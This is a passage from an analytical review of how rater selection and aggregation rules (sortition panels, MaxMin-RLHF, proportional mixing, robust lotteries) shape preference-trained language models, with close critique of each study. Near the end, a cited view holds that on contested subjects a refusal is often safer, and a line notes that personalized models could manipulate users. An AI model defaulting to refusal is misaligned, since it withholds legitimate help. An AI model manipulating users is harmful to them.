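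The larger difference from election polling is that nobody ever counts the true preferences. Hanretty could diagnose Survation's error only by putting the actual election result into the model. The day before the election, 13 forecasts agreed on a Labour landslide, and nobody could tell from them that all 13 were too high. Developers who compare several rater pools are always in that position. If the pools all come from similar paid platforms, they may agree because they share a bias.

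A partial substitute would be to recruit a small random sample of users, follow up with those who don't respond, and have the sample judge a few hundred of the same pairs as the ordinary pool. Large gaps between the two groups' judgments would reveal errors of the kind that misled pollsters in 2024. As in any survey, some users would still refuse to take part. Focaldata takes its targets for political interest from the British Election Study, which has a far higher response rate than ordinary polls, but still adjusts those targets for people who didn't answer.

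## Training experiments with reweighted or selected raters

Few researchers have tested with real raters whether correcting the rater pool changes how the trained model behaves. They found that changing whose feedback counts can change the model, but the one study that directly compared population weights with no weights found a small effect. Nobody seems to have trained a reward model on MRP estimates.

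### A lottery for choosing raters

Sana and colleagues borrowed their method from citizens' assemblies, whose organizers often choose members by sortition, a lottery designed to make the panel resemble the public. They started with the 1,394 PRISM raters who had given usable comparisons. A panel had to match American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each category's share of seats could differ from its share of adults by up to a tenth, so a category with 20 percent of adults could fill 18 to 22 percent of the seats. The largest panel that met these rules had 145 members.

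Many panels can satisfy the quotas, and an algorithm called LEXIMIN sets the probability of choosing each one. It makes the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on, and it gives people with the same traits the same chance. Suppose a pool has 90 young raters and ten old ones, and a panel of ten needs five of each. Every old rater then has a 50 percent chance of selection and every young one has about 5.6 percent. This nine-to-one ratio matches the ratio of their poststratification weights. With seven traits the match isn't exact, but the lottery has much the same effect as raking. It also limits the weights, because nobody's chance can exceed 100 percent, which in the experiment's pool is 9.6 times the average chance.

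The researchers used the lottery in two ways. For the Hard Panel, they drew one panel and trained only on its members' 5,737 pairs. For the Soft Panel, they used the whole pool's pairs and weighted each rater by their chance of being selected. In both cases, they averaged each rater's penalties first. They also trained one model on the full pool without weights and another on 230 raters from PRISM's American sample.

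All the models started from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta had not trained to follow instructions. Each received 3,538 DPO updates, enough for two passes over the full dataset. The Hard Panel had a tenth of the data, so its model trained on each pair about 20 times.

### The test against a public constitution

To test the models on something other than PRISM, Sana and colleagues used a "constitution" of 75 principles for AI behavior that Huang and colleagues published in 2024. About 1,000 American adults, chosen to be broadly representative in age, gender, income and region, had proposed 1,127 statements for it and cast 38,252 votes. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, and every model answered all 3,000. GPT-5.2 then ranked the five models' answers to each question five times, with the answers in random order each time.

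The table's last column shows how often each model's answer ranked above another model's. The numbers of passes follow from the dataset sizes.

| Model | Raters | Pairs | Passes over the data | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 61.5% |
| American sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 53.0% |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 50.1% |
| Full pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 48.2% |
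| Base model | – | – | 0 | 37.2% |

The Hard Panel won 61.8 percent of direct comparisons with the full-pool model (95 percent interval 60.2 to 63.4), and the Soft Panel won 52.0 percent (50.6 to 53.4). The five models ranked in the same order when the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

Sana and colleagues conclude that representative panels improve training, and that the benefit grows with model size. The Soft Panel's lead over the full pool and the Hard Panel's lead over the American sample both grew with size, but the Hard Panel's lead over the full pool did not grow steadily. Measured by the average number of rivals beaten, on a scale from 0 to 4, that lead was 0.49 for the smallest model, 0.56 for the middle one and 0.53 for the largest. The largest model also came from an earlier Llama release than the other two, so size was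 not the only difference.

### Why the Hard Panel did better

A proof in the same paper makes the Hard Panel's success hard to attribute to representativeness. A rater whose chance of selection is π contributes 1/145 of the Hard Panel's loss when selected and nothing otherwise. Averaged over many draws of the lottery,

average Hard Panel loss = sum over raters of (π × rater's average penalty) / 145

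The chances add up to 145, so this is exactly the Soft Panel's loss. The two methods give each group the same influence on average, yet the Hard Panel's win rate against the full pool was 11.8 points above 50%, while the Soft Panel's was only 2.0 points above.

The proof applies to the losses, and a model trained on one panel can behave differently from a model trained on the average of all panels. Dividing each batch's loss by its total weight also slightly reduces the effect of the Soft Panel's largest weights. Still, if most of the improvement came from matching the public's traits, the Soft Panel should have gained much more than it did. Some of its 2-point gain may not even come from demographics, because the full-pool model counted every comparison equally and so gave more influence to raters who made more comparisons.

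Sana and colleagues suggest two reasons why the Hard Panel beat the American sample. LEXIMIN gives people with rare combinations of traits a reasonable chance of selection, and it gives people with identical traits the same chance. But the Soft Panel used these same chances as its weights, so neither reason explains why the Hard Panel did so much better than the Soft Panel.

One possible explanation is chance in which raters were selected. The quotas don't control for preferences such as a taste for longer answers. If half the pool prefers longer answers, the share in a random panel of 145 will typically differ from that by about 4 percentage points, and a panel can differ from the pool on many such preferences at once. The reported intervals don't include this uncertainty because they come from resampling the judge's rankings, not from drawing new panels. The results from the smaller models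 don't test this explanation either, since those models were apparently trained on the same panel.

Repeated passes over the training data may also have helped. Models trained for more passes over their data ranked higher, and the two with equal numbers of passes were nearly tied. Training started from a base model, which makes repetition more likely to matter, because much of what such a model learns from DPO is how to answer a question at all.

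The researchers did check a related explanation, that the models trained on small datasets had changed more during training. The Hard Panel model's parameters had moved 0.275 percent from their starting values, compared with 0.240 percent for the full pool. The researchers retrained the Hard Panel model for 2,200 steps and the American sample model for 2,100, which made the amounts of change similar. The models' ranking stayed the same, and the Hard Panel's lead over the full pool shrank only from 0.53 to 0.50.

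That rules out the size of the change as the main cause, but 2,200 steps still meant about 12 passes over the Hard Panel's data. The check is some evidence that repetition isn't the whole explanation. After about 12 passes each, the Hard Panel won 61 percent of its comparisons and the American sample won 53 percent.

The panel's nationality is another reason to doubt that closeness to American values explained the results. Of its 145 members, 56 were in the United States, 27 were in Britain, and the rest were elsewhere. Sana and colleagues allowed this because they could not fill all the quotas with Americans. A British Catholic of the right age and education, for example, could fill a place meant for an American Catholic. If closeness to American values were the explanation, one might expect the American sample to do at least as well as this panel, though the American sample had fewer demographic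 quotas.

Using GPT-5.2 as the judge adds uncertainty. Its repeated rankings agreed well with each other, but the study doesn't compare them with rankings by people. The judge also had a slight bias toward length, choosing the longer of two answers 53.7 percent of the time. For this bias alone to produce the Soft Panel's 52.0 percent win rate, the Soft Panel's answers would have to be longer than the full pool's on about 77 percent of questions. Length is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but other biases in the judge could matter because the advantage is only 2 points.

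Two controls would help to separate these explanations. The first is to train on random groups of 145 raters chosen without quotas, with the same number of passes. If these groups did as well as the panels, the benefit would come from using a small dataset many times. The second is to train on several panels from the same lottery. If the results varied widely between panels, the published result would mostly reflect a lucky draw.

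*Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, the version of the study presented at ICML in 2026, adds tests of other panel sizes, other weighting functions and a second preference dataset. Its conclusion is more cautious, calling the correction "useful but dataset-dependent". The Hard Panel still gives the best result on PRISM, but the Soft Panel is more competitive when selecting a panel means discarding much higher-quality data. A developer choosing between the two methods therefore has to consider the quality of the discarded comparisons as well as who made them.

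### Training on one group's feedback

Training separate models on ratings from different groups is a stronger test of whether raters matter. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person judged five responses to prompts about gender, drawn from a set of 1,761, rating each on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The responses came from a model without safety training, so many were offensive.

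Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18 percent lower than women's. If half of women called a response toxic, about 45 percent of otherwise similar men would. Black raters' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44 percent higher than White raters', and conservatives' were 27 percent higher than liberals'. Raters within each group also disagreed a lot. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters.

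The researchers then used DPO to train seven language models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, separately on equal numbers of ratings from two contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' responses for emotional awareness and toxicity. Across the seven models, training on liberals' feedback instead of conservatives' raised the emotional awareness score by 0.049, or about 5 percentage points according to the paper. Using White raters' feedback instead of Black raters' raised it by 0.046, and using women's feedback instead of men's lowered the toxicity score by 0.035. The first two changes had no clear effect on toxicity, and the third had no clear effect on emotional awareness.

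The feedback therefore changed the models measurably, but the scores don't show that any model served its own group better. Black raters had found the original responses more emotionally aware than White raters had, and models trained on Black raters' feedback got lower scores from GPT-4o-mini. Those models may have been less emotionally aware by anyone's standard, or GPT-4o-mini's scoring may be closer to White raters' judgments. Having members of each group rate the trained models could show which is true, but the study didn't do this. The longer 2025 version of *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* reports that two human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 85 percent of 50 responses, a sample too small to settle a question about group differences.

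The same paper lists 748 White raters and 138 Black raters. At five responses each, the Black raters supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, and the White group's ratings had to be cut to the same number. With so little training data, the results depend on fairly few people, though the effect was consistent across the seven models.

### Who rates compared with how ratings are combined

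Ali and colleagues also varied how they processed the ratings. The table compares the effects on toxicity, using the differences between their pooled results.

| Change in training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's feedback instead of men's | 0.035 |
| Five-point scale instead of two options | 0.044 |
| Every rating kept instead of a majority vote | 0.084 |
| DPO instead of GRPO | 0.139 |

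GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that generates several answers to a prompt and rewards those that score above the average. In the last row, both methods trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together.

Replacing every man with a woman had the smallest effect of the four, and a developer correcting an unbalanced pool would replace far fewer raters. If the effect is proportional to the share of women, going from 60 to 50 percent men would lower the toxicity score by only 0.0035. This result covers only men and women rating toxicity, and other groups may differ more on other questions. But a developer who reweights raters and changes the processing at the same time could easily mistake one effect for the other.

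Some of the processing effects are partly due to differences in the amount of data. The researchers made the two-option scale by converting five-point ratings and dropping the neutral ones, so the model trained on that scale learned from fewer ratings. The difference in the amount of data is larger for the effects of how disagreement was handled.

| Treatment of several ratings of one response | Reduction in toxicity from the untrained model |
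|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average them | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| Use the first rater only | 0.146 |
| Use only responses on which all raters agree | 0.039 |

Raters disagreed about roughly 85 percent of responses, so the last method kept only about 260 of the 1,761. Its poor result is weak evidence about the value of disagreement, because almost any method would perform worse after losing that much data.

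Comparing the average with the first rater's score is more informative because both produce one record per response. Averaging reduced toxicity by 0.229, compared with 0.146 for a single rating, so the other raters' scores helped. Ali and colleagues interpret this as evidence that disagreement contains useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views. But averaging three ratings also reduces random error, and it blends a minority's view with everyone else's. Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, so the experiment is stronger evidence for using all the ratings than for preserving minority views.

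Lower toxicity is also a one-sided measure of success, because a method that made the model politer than most raters wanted would still score well. To measure representation, the researchers would need to compare the model's behavior with what a population wants, as Sana and colleagues tried to do.

### Correcting for individual leanings

Instead of changing how much each rater counts, a developer can estimate what each rater tends to favor and allow for it. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, add one number per rater to the DPO formula. The developer first names an attribute, such as length. If δ is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, and θ is the rater's leaning toward long answers, then

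P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(score of A − score of B + θ × (δ of A − δ of B))

If a rater has a θ of 1 and the model scores a long and a short answer equally, ordinary DPO pushes the model with a strength of 0.50 whichever answer the rater chooses. With the correction, the strength is 0.73 if the rater chooses the short answer but only 0.27 if the rater chooses the long one, because the rater's leaning already explains part of that choice. The method in effect reweights comparisons, but the weight depends on what the rater chose and not on the rater's group.

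In a test with 60 simulated raters who favored answers signed with certain kinds of names, ordinary DPO raised the probability of a favored signature from about 0.5 to 0.96. The correction removed 81 to 95 percent of that shift. The MultiPref dataset has 10,461 comparisons, each judged by four raters from a pool of 227 real people. On this dataset, the correction removed about half of DPO's tendency to make answers longer, with no loss of quality in the paper's tests.

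Ferrara and colleagues prove that comparisons can show that one rater likes length more than another, but not whether the whole pool likes it too much. If every rater's θ rises by 1 and the score of every long answer falls by 1, all the predicted choices stay the same. The British polls of 2024 had the same limitation. The developer has to decide how often the trained model should give long answers, by keeping the original model's rate or setting a target. If users also prefer long answers, removing the raters' leaning would make the model less representative. Information about the target population would help with this decision, but the method doesn't use any.

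### Starting from a representative survey

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) avoided unbalanced rater pools by starting with respondents to a large international survey on values. They chose 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching each national sample on sex, age and education. Language models then turned each person's answers into realistic questions with a preferred and a rejected reply. This produced about 500,000 comparisons, or roughly 250 per person.

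Researchers used DPO to train a separate version of Llama-3.1-8B for each of five countries. On a different measure of national culture, based on surveys of managers, the trained models had up to 27.7 percent lower average error than strong alternatives. In India, Brazil and Japan, a total of 176 people judged the new models' answers more typical of their country's values.

This is promising for countries where paid raters are scarce, but no survey respondent compared two chatbot answers. The training data therefore depend on how well a language model can guess, from someone's views on matters such as work and family, which answer they would prefer. The human test also used the 36 questions on which the models' scores differed most, so the difference on ordinary questions is probably smaller. The comparisons don't include a model trained on an unbalanced sample of the same survey, which would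 show how much the careful sampling contributed.

The answers that raters compare matter as well as the choice of raters. When Zhang and colleagues used ordinary repeated samples from one model as the candidate answers, none of the training methods they tried could steer a model effectively toward a given value. *PLURAL* avoids this problem by comparing deliberately opposed answers. In a simulation with PRISM data, *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) found that a jury's makeup and voting rule mattered most when the jurors' preferences differed widely.

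A model that moves closer to a country's average views can still move away from the views of groups within it. *Population Fidelity* (2026) measured how well models reproduced the views of demographic subgroups before and after cultural fine-tuning. After fine-tuning for Germany, the match improved in 42.5 percent of 1,440 comparisons across the surveyed countries and worsened in 49.7 percent. Among subgroups in Germany, it improved in only 18 of 48 cases.

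Training a model toward the groups it serves worst can also make it worse for other groups. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that fine-tuned each model toward the five demographic profiles whose views it had matched worst, then tested it on 58 others. For Bielik, a Polish language model, the five worst-served profiles were all American before training and all elderly Chinese afterward. The model's error for one group of men over 65 rose to three and a half times its earlier level.

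## Rules and experiments that protect small groups

Weighting, sortition and MRP can make sampling fairer, but a group with 15 percent of the raters can still lose every vote. How well the group fares depends on the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns everyone's preferences into one choice.

### Four rules, four results

Suppose a population has three groups, and everyone scores three possible answers from 0 to 10. Members of the same group give each answer the same score, and a given score means the same thing in every group.

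| Group | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest (60%) | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Middle (25%) | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Smallest (15%) | 0 | 2 | 10 |

Majority choice selects A, the favorite of 60 percent. Average utility selects B. The max-min rule, which compares options by their lowest score from any group, selects C because no group scores it below 4. Proportional mixing selects each group's favorite in proportion to the group's size.

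| Rule | Result | Largest | Middle | Smallest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority choice | A | 9 | 2 | 0 | 5.9 |
| Average utility | B | 8 | 10 | 2 | 7.6 |
| Max-min, one answer | C | 4 | 4 | 10 | 4.9 |
| Max-min, mixing allowed | B and C, half the time each | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6.3 |
| Proportional mixing | A 60%, B 25%, C 15% | 8.0 | 4.3 | 2.0 | 6.2 |

The rules disagree even with perfect information about the population. If people always choose the answer they score higher, and all pairs are equally common, Nash learning picks A, but a standard reward model picks B because B wins 62.5 percent of its comparisons and A wins 60 percent.

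Language models can vary their answers, which matters a lot for max-min. Giving B and C half the time each guarantees every group at least 6, compared with 4 for C alone. This mix also does better than proportional mixing, both for the worst-off group and on average. Proportional mixing therefore needs a justification other than welfare, such as the idea that raters have authority and each group is entitled to a say in proportion to its size.

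### MaxMin-RLHF and the size of the minority

In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues applied the max-min rule to training with a method called MaxMin-RLHF.

1. The developer sorts raters into groups, either by known traits or by clustering their choices.
2. Each group's comparisons train a separate reward model.
3. During reinforcement learning, the developer repeatedly finds the group whose reward model gives the language model's answers the lowest average score, and trains toward that group's preferences.

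Group size still matters in the second step, even though the third ignores it, because a small group's reward model has few comparisons to learn from. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated an experiment from the original study in which a language model wrote film reviews. The majority wanted positive reviews and the minority wanted short ones. The trained model didn't serve the minority roughly as well as the majority until the minority supplied about 20 percent of the data.

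Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, assumes that all groups care about the same few traits but weight them differently. The reward model learns the traits from everyone's comparisons, so it needs a small group's own comparisons mainly to learn that group's weights. Like partial pooling, this uses data from other groups to improve estimates for a small one. The language model then trains on the max-min rule as before.

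Mukherjee and colleagues tested both methods with simulated preferences. In their main test, on film reviews, the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority cared mostly about positive ones and somewhat about length. In a second test, on school math problems, the majority wanted short solutions and the minority wanted step-by-step explanations, and both groups gave some weight to correctness. The table shows how often the trained model's answers scored higher under the minority's scoring rule than those of a max-min model trained on the true scores. A result of 50 percent would mean that having to learn the preferences did not hurt the minority.

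| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Math, MaxMin | Math, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.4% | 25.3% | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 25.2% | 26.0% | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | – | – | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 31.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% |

The largest gain from sharing, 20.4 percentage points, came on the math problems with a minority of 5 percent. On the same task, MaxMin did better than sharing with minorities of 15 and 20 percent. Sharing may pull a group's estimate toward everyone else's even when the group has enough data of its own, which would explain this result. But MaxMin also did much better with a minority of 1 percent than with one of 5 percent, so random variation between training runs probably explains some of the pattern.

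The study also states an error bound for SharedRep that shrinks as the whole dataset grows, regardless of the group's size. That can't hold for every group, because when a group has made only one comparison, the data contain almost no information about its weights.

These experiments varied the size of one minority but always used two groups, so they test fragmentation only indirectly. If the math results carried over, splitting a 20 percent minority into four 5 percent groups with different preferences would move each group from MaxMin's best result to its worst.

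### Separating groups that want opposite things

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) compared a single reward model with separate ones for each group. The researchers simulated 60 raters, who made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. Twenty raters wanted concise answers, 20 detailed ones, and 20 technical, formal ones. Each rater followed their group's preference 80 to 85 percent of the time. The researchers clustered raters by the length and wording of the answers each had chosen, without using the true groups, and trained a simple reward model on each cluster.

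| Group | One reward model | Separate reward models |
|---|---|---|
| First | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Second | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Third | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Overall | 46.9% | 67.9% |

The single model predicted choices less accurately than a coin toss. The paper calls the second group the majority and the others minorities, but all three groups were the same size. The results therefore show that averaging incompatible preferences can fail everyone, but they provide little evidence about whether large groups' preferences override those of small ones.

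The gain in overall accuracy is too large to be due to chance. The narrower gap between the best- and worst-served groups, 9.6 points instead of 15.9, is much less certain. The test set contained a quarter of the raters, so each group had about 80 comparisons and its accuracy has a margin of error of about 11 points.

Clustering helped much less with real raters. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, divided 21 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts into two clusters. A single reward model predicted 52.1 percent of choices, and separate models for the two clusters predicted 53.2 and 52.7 percent. All three figures are so close to the 50 percent expected from guessing that the reward models may have been too weak to detect differences between the clusters. Still, real raters rarely divide as neatly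 as simulated ones, so a developer shouldn't expect a gain of 21 points.

### Repairing an existing reward model

A developer can also check which groups an existing reward model serves badly and try to correct the model. In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) compared nine public reward models with the choices of PRISM's raters. For each model, they calculated how often it preferred the same answer as each group's members, then subtracted the lowest group's rate from the highest. Across the nine models, this gap ranged from 7.8 to 16.1 percentage points for religion, 2.7 to 8.1 for location and 0.8 to 5.6 for gender.

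This ranking partly reflects the number of groups. Li and colleagues list ten religious groups but only three genders, and the gap between the highest and lowest estimates is usually larger when there are more groups. If a reward model served everyone equally well, and each group's figure had a typical error of 2 points, the gap would average about 3 points with three groups and 6 with ten. The study's significance tests suggest that the differences by ethnicity are real for all nine models. However, the tests overstate the certainty because they treat every comparison as independent, even though each rater supplied many of them.

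For the proposed repair, FaRM, the researchers had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as members of different groups, and found pairs of answers that a reward model scored very differently. They then adjusted the reward model to score both answers in each pair equally, with a penalty for moving too far from its original parameters. Across nine traits, the average gap fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points for a model based on Gemma and from 5.5 to 3.1 for one based on Llama.

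The repaired models became worse at distinguishing good answers from bad ones. On a standard test, the Llama model's score fell from 91.6 to 81.8 for ordinary chat and from 94.5 to 86.1 for reasoning. This trade-off is built into the method, since a reward model that gave every answer the same score would completely close the gap between paired answers but be useless. Li and colleagues report that agreement rose for the groups the models had served worst, so the smaller gap doesn't come only from serving other groups less well. But the training answers reflect a language model's portrayal of each group, and real members might not recognize themselves in them.

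### Proportional mixing from ordinary comparisons

MaxMin-RLHF and FaRM both need raters to be divided into groups. *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) approximates proportional mixing from anonymous comparisons, without knowing which group each rater belongs to.

1. For each answer, find the rival that beats it most often, and note the share of people who still prefer the answer to that rival. Call this share u. No more than that share can have the answer as their favorite, because people prefer their favorite to every rival.
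2. Give each answer with a probability equal to its u divided by the sum of all the u values.

In the example with three groups, A gets 60 percent in its toughest comparison, B gets 40 percent in its own and C gets 15 percent. These add up to 115 percent, so each is divided by that total, and the model gives A 52 percent of the time, B 35 percent and C 13 percent. The true shares are 60, 25 and 15 percent.

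The mismatch is unavoidable because the comparisons fit more than one population. They would be the same if 45 percent of people favored A, 40 percent favored B and 15 percent favored C, provided that C's supporters rank A second and that B's supporters who rank A second make up 15 percent of the population. The method guarantees every answer at least 1/1.15, or 87 percent, of its supporters' share in either population. The guarantee weakens as the sum of the u values rises, which tends to happen when many answers each have a substantial share of supporters.

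The rule also limits what a group can gain by lying. If the smallest group pretended to prefer A to B, it would lower B's u and raise C's probability from 13 to 15 percent. No other false ranking would gain the group more.

No method can both guarantee each group some representation and always choose an answer that beats every other by majority. In the example, A beats every other answer, so always choosing it leaves the other 40 percent unrepresented. Kim and colleagues let developers choose a compromise between these goals by multiplying each u by e^(βu) before dividing by the total. Setting β to 0 gives the method above. At β = 10, A's probability is above 91 percent and C's is below half a percent.

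The experiment used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The representation score in the table is the lowest ratio, across all films, of a film's probability to the share of people who liked it best. A score of 1 means that every film's probability equals that share.

| Method | Wins against a random film | Representation score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77.7% | 0 |
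| Proportional, β = 0 | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| Proportional, very high β | 77.8% | 0 |

Full proportional mixing therefore lowers popularity by about 18 points. The method has not yet shown a clear benefit with language models. Kim and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on choices made by another language model playing two groups of raters. For preferences about the level of expertise, the representation score was 0.54 with β at 0 and 0.52 with ordinary DPO. For informativeness, it was 0.14 with both. For style, DPO did better, scoring 0.80 compared with 0.75. A classifier estimated these scores from the models' answers, so small differences mean little.

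### Several reward models that reproduce the vote

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward model with a small weighted set. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward models that score the first answer higher equals the share of people who prefer it. If 70 percent of people prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, reward models with 70 percent of the weight should score the blunt answer higher.

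The training data must record how raters split on each pair, so several people have to judge it.

1. Train a reward model on the vote shares, such as 0.75 when three of four raters chose the first answer.
2. For every pair, calculate the difference between the actual vote share and the share that the current set predicts.
3. Train another reward model on those differences, add it to the set, and choose new weights for all the models to fit the votes as closely as possible.
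4. Repeat until further models stop helping.

The developer then trains a separate version of the chatbot with each reward model. They can show users answers from several versions, choose the version that suits a particular user, or pick one at random according to the weights, which comes close to proportional mixing.

Halpern and colleagues built sets of up to eight reward models on four datasets. Two to four models were enough to match the votes better than any single model that only picks a winner for each pair, and the gains leveled off at around six. That baseline is fairly easy to beat, because even a single Bradley–Terry model also predicts vote shares. More usefully, the reward models within a set ranked new answers differently, so they had learned distinct preferences.

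A good average fit can still leave out a small group. In the example with three groups, a reward model that ranks the answers A, B, C has an average squared error of 0.114. Adding a second model that ranks them B, C, A, with 40 percent of the weight, cuts the error to 0.0075. The fit now looks nearly perfect, but neither model puts C first, so the smallest group is not represented. Squaring keeps the error small, because ignoring 15 percent of people on one pair gives a squared error of only 0.15², or 0.0225, for that pair.

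Halpern and colleagues also prove that developers can remove outliers, meaning reward models that disagree unusually often with the population, without harming calibration much. This protects users from extreme views, but a distinctive minority's reward model can also disagree that often. In the example, the smallest group's ranking disagrees with 68 percent of the population's choices, more than twice the 32 percent for the best single ranking. At the strictest setting the theorem allows, that group's reward model would count as an outlier.

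### Robust lotteries on LMArena and HUMAINE

Maximal lotteries, the mixtures that Nash learning aims for, protect against any rival answer but not against a change in who is voting. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds protection against such a change and uses it to choose among existing chatbots rather than to train one.

1. For each group, calculate how often each chatbot beats each of the others.
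2. Choose a number ρ between 0 and 1, the largest part of the total weight that could move from some groups to others.
3. Find the mixture of chatbots with the best guaranteed win rate, assuming the least favorable shift in weights and the strongest opponent.

When ρ is 0, the rule is an ordinary maximal lottery. When ρ is 1, all the weight can move to one group, so the rule has to choose the mixture that is best for the group it serves worst. In the example with three groups, the rule always chooses A until ρ passes 0.1, because the largest group keeps at least half the weight until then. When ρ is 1, the group of 15 percent counts as much as the group of 60 percent, and the rule gives each of the three answers a third of the time.

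Khalaf and colleagues applied the method to 37,109 votes on 23 models from LMArena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. They grouped the votes by prompt language (English, Polish, Russian or Chinese). The ordinary maximal lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro. With ρ at 1, the mixture also included DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On held-back votes, the guaranteed win rate rose for the worst-served languages and fell modestly for the best-served. The mixture was also more stable, as the gap between win rates on the original and held-back votes shrank from about 6 points to 2.

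The results on HUMAINE were similar when the researchers grouped raters by ethnicity. The smallest ethnic group cast 1,392 votes across the 105 possible pairs of 15 models, or only about 13 per pair.

Samples that small make it hard to tell real differences from chance. Khalaf and colleagues report that language groups often prefer opposite models, with "reversal" rates of 42 to 47 percent for the five most disputed pairs. In the top pair, votes on English prompts (54) favored Opus 4, while votes in each of the other three languages (32 in total) favored Gemini 2.0 Flash. The 47 percent rate is the chance that two randomly drawn votes come from opposite sides of that divide, 2 × (54/86) × (32/86). It accounts for which model each language group favored but not by how much, and the Chinese result rests on five votes. The researchers also picked these pairs because they were the most extreme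 of 253.

They offer a formula for choosing ρ from the amount of data. For LMArena's four languages, it gives a ρ of about 0.02 at 95 percent confidence. The formula accounts only for error in the groups' shares of the votes, not in what each group prefers. A developer who chooses a much higher ρ is therefore deciding to protect small groups, and should justify the choice on those grounds.

### Who counts as worst off

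Max-min can make nearly everyone much worse off for the sake of very few people. If the smallest group in the example shrank to 1 percent and the largest grew to 74 percent, the rule would still choose C when it had to pick one answer. C's average utility would be 4.1, compared with 8.4 for B.

A rule that favors the worst-off group is also sensitive to measurement error. Suppose ten groups are equally satisfied, and a developer has measured nine of them precisely but has only a few raters from the tenth. The tenth group will look worst off nearly half the time by chance, and training will then try to correct a gap that doesn't exist. Dividing raters into more groups makes this problem worse because more of the groups will be poorly measured.

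Reward scores may not be comparable between groups. A reward model's scores have no fixed zero point, so adding ten to all of one group's scores could stop that group from ever appearing worst off. A developer using MaxMin-RLHF has to choose a zero point, perhaps by measuring each group's gain over the original language model. Robust lotteries avoid this problem because they use win rates instead of scores.

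Whoever draws the boundaries between groups can change the result without changing anyone's preferences. In the example, the middle group gives C an average of 4. Suppose a third of its members score C at 0 and the rest at 6, and someone counts them as two groups. C's lowest score drops to 0, and B, with a lowest score of 2, becomes the max-min choice. Halpern and colleagues avoid predefined groups partly because members of the same group can disagree sharply. But without groups, nobody can check whether a particular minority does badly.

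A minimum standard seems more sensible than strict max-min. A developer could require that every group with enough raters to measure gets at least a certain score, then maximize the average. With a minimum of 4, the best mixture in the example uses B three-quarters of the time and C one-quarter. The smallest group gets 4, the same minimum that C alone provides, but the average is 6.9 instead of 4.9.

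Mixing gives some users answers they dislike. Under proportional mixing, members of the smallest group receive A 60 percent of the time, although they score it at 0. That may be tolerable for story ideas, where variety is welcome and a user can ask again, but it makes no sense for the dose of a medicine. Halpern and colleagues add that on highly contested subjects, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than a faithful sample of public opinion.

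### Personalized models and shared rules

If each group in the example had its own model, everyone would get their favorite answer, and average utility would be 9.4, compared with at most 7.6 for any single answer. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that developers should adapt models to individuals for this reason. A model trained for the average user may suit hardly anyone, because people who agree with the majority on one matter often disagree with it on another. If 60 percent of users hold the majority view on each of ten unrelated matters of style, only about 0.6 percent hold it on all ten.

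Gârbacea answers the objection about cost with methods that store a small set of adjustments for each user instead of a whole model, and cites gains of 15 to 30 percent on a benchmark of personalized tasks. Those gains require information about users, which creates a privacy risk and which a model could use to manipulate them. A model that always confirms a user's views could also keep those views from developing. Halpern and colleagues prefer a small set of models partly to avoid such echo chambers.

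The objection to personalization most relevant to aggregation is that some rules have to be the same for everyone. If a chatbot behaves differently for every user, nobody can easily audit it or hold its developer to a standard. Gârbacea accepts this and proposes limits on what developers may personalize.

| Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Personalize freely | Tone, length, format, level of expertise |
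| Personalize with safeguards | Value-laden or sensitive topics, vulnerable users |
| Keep the same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, harm to other people |

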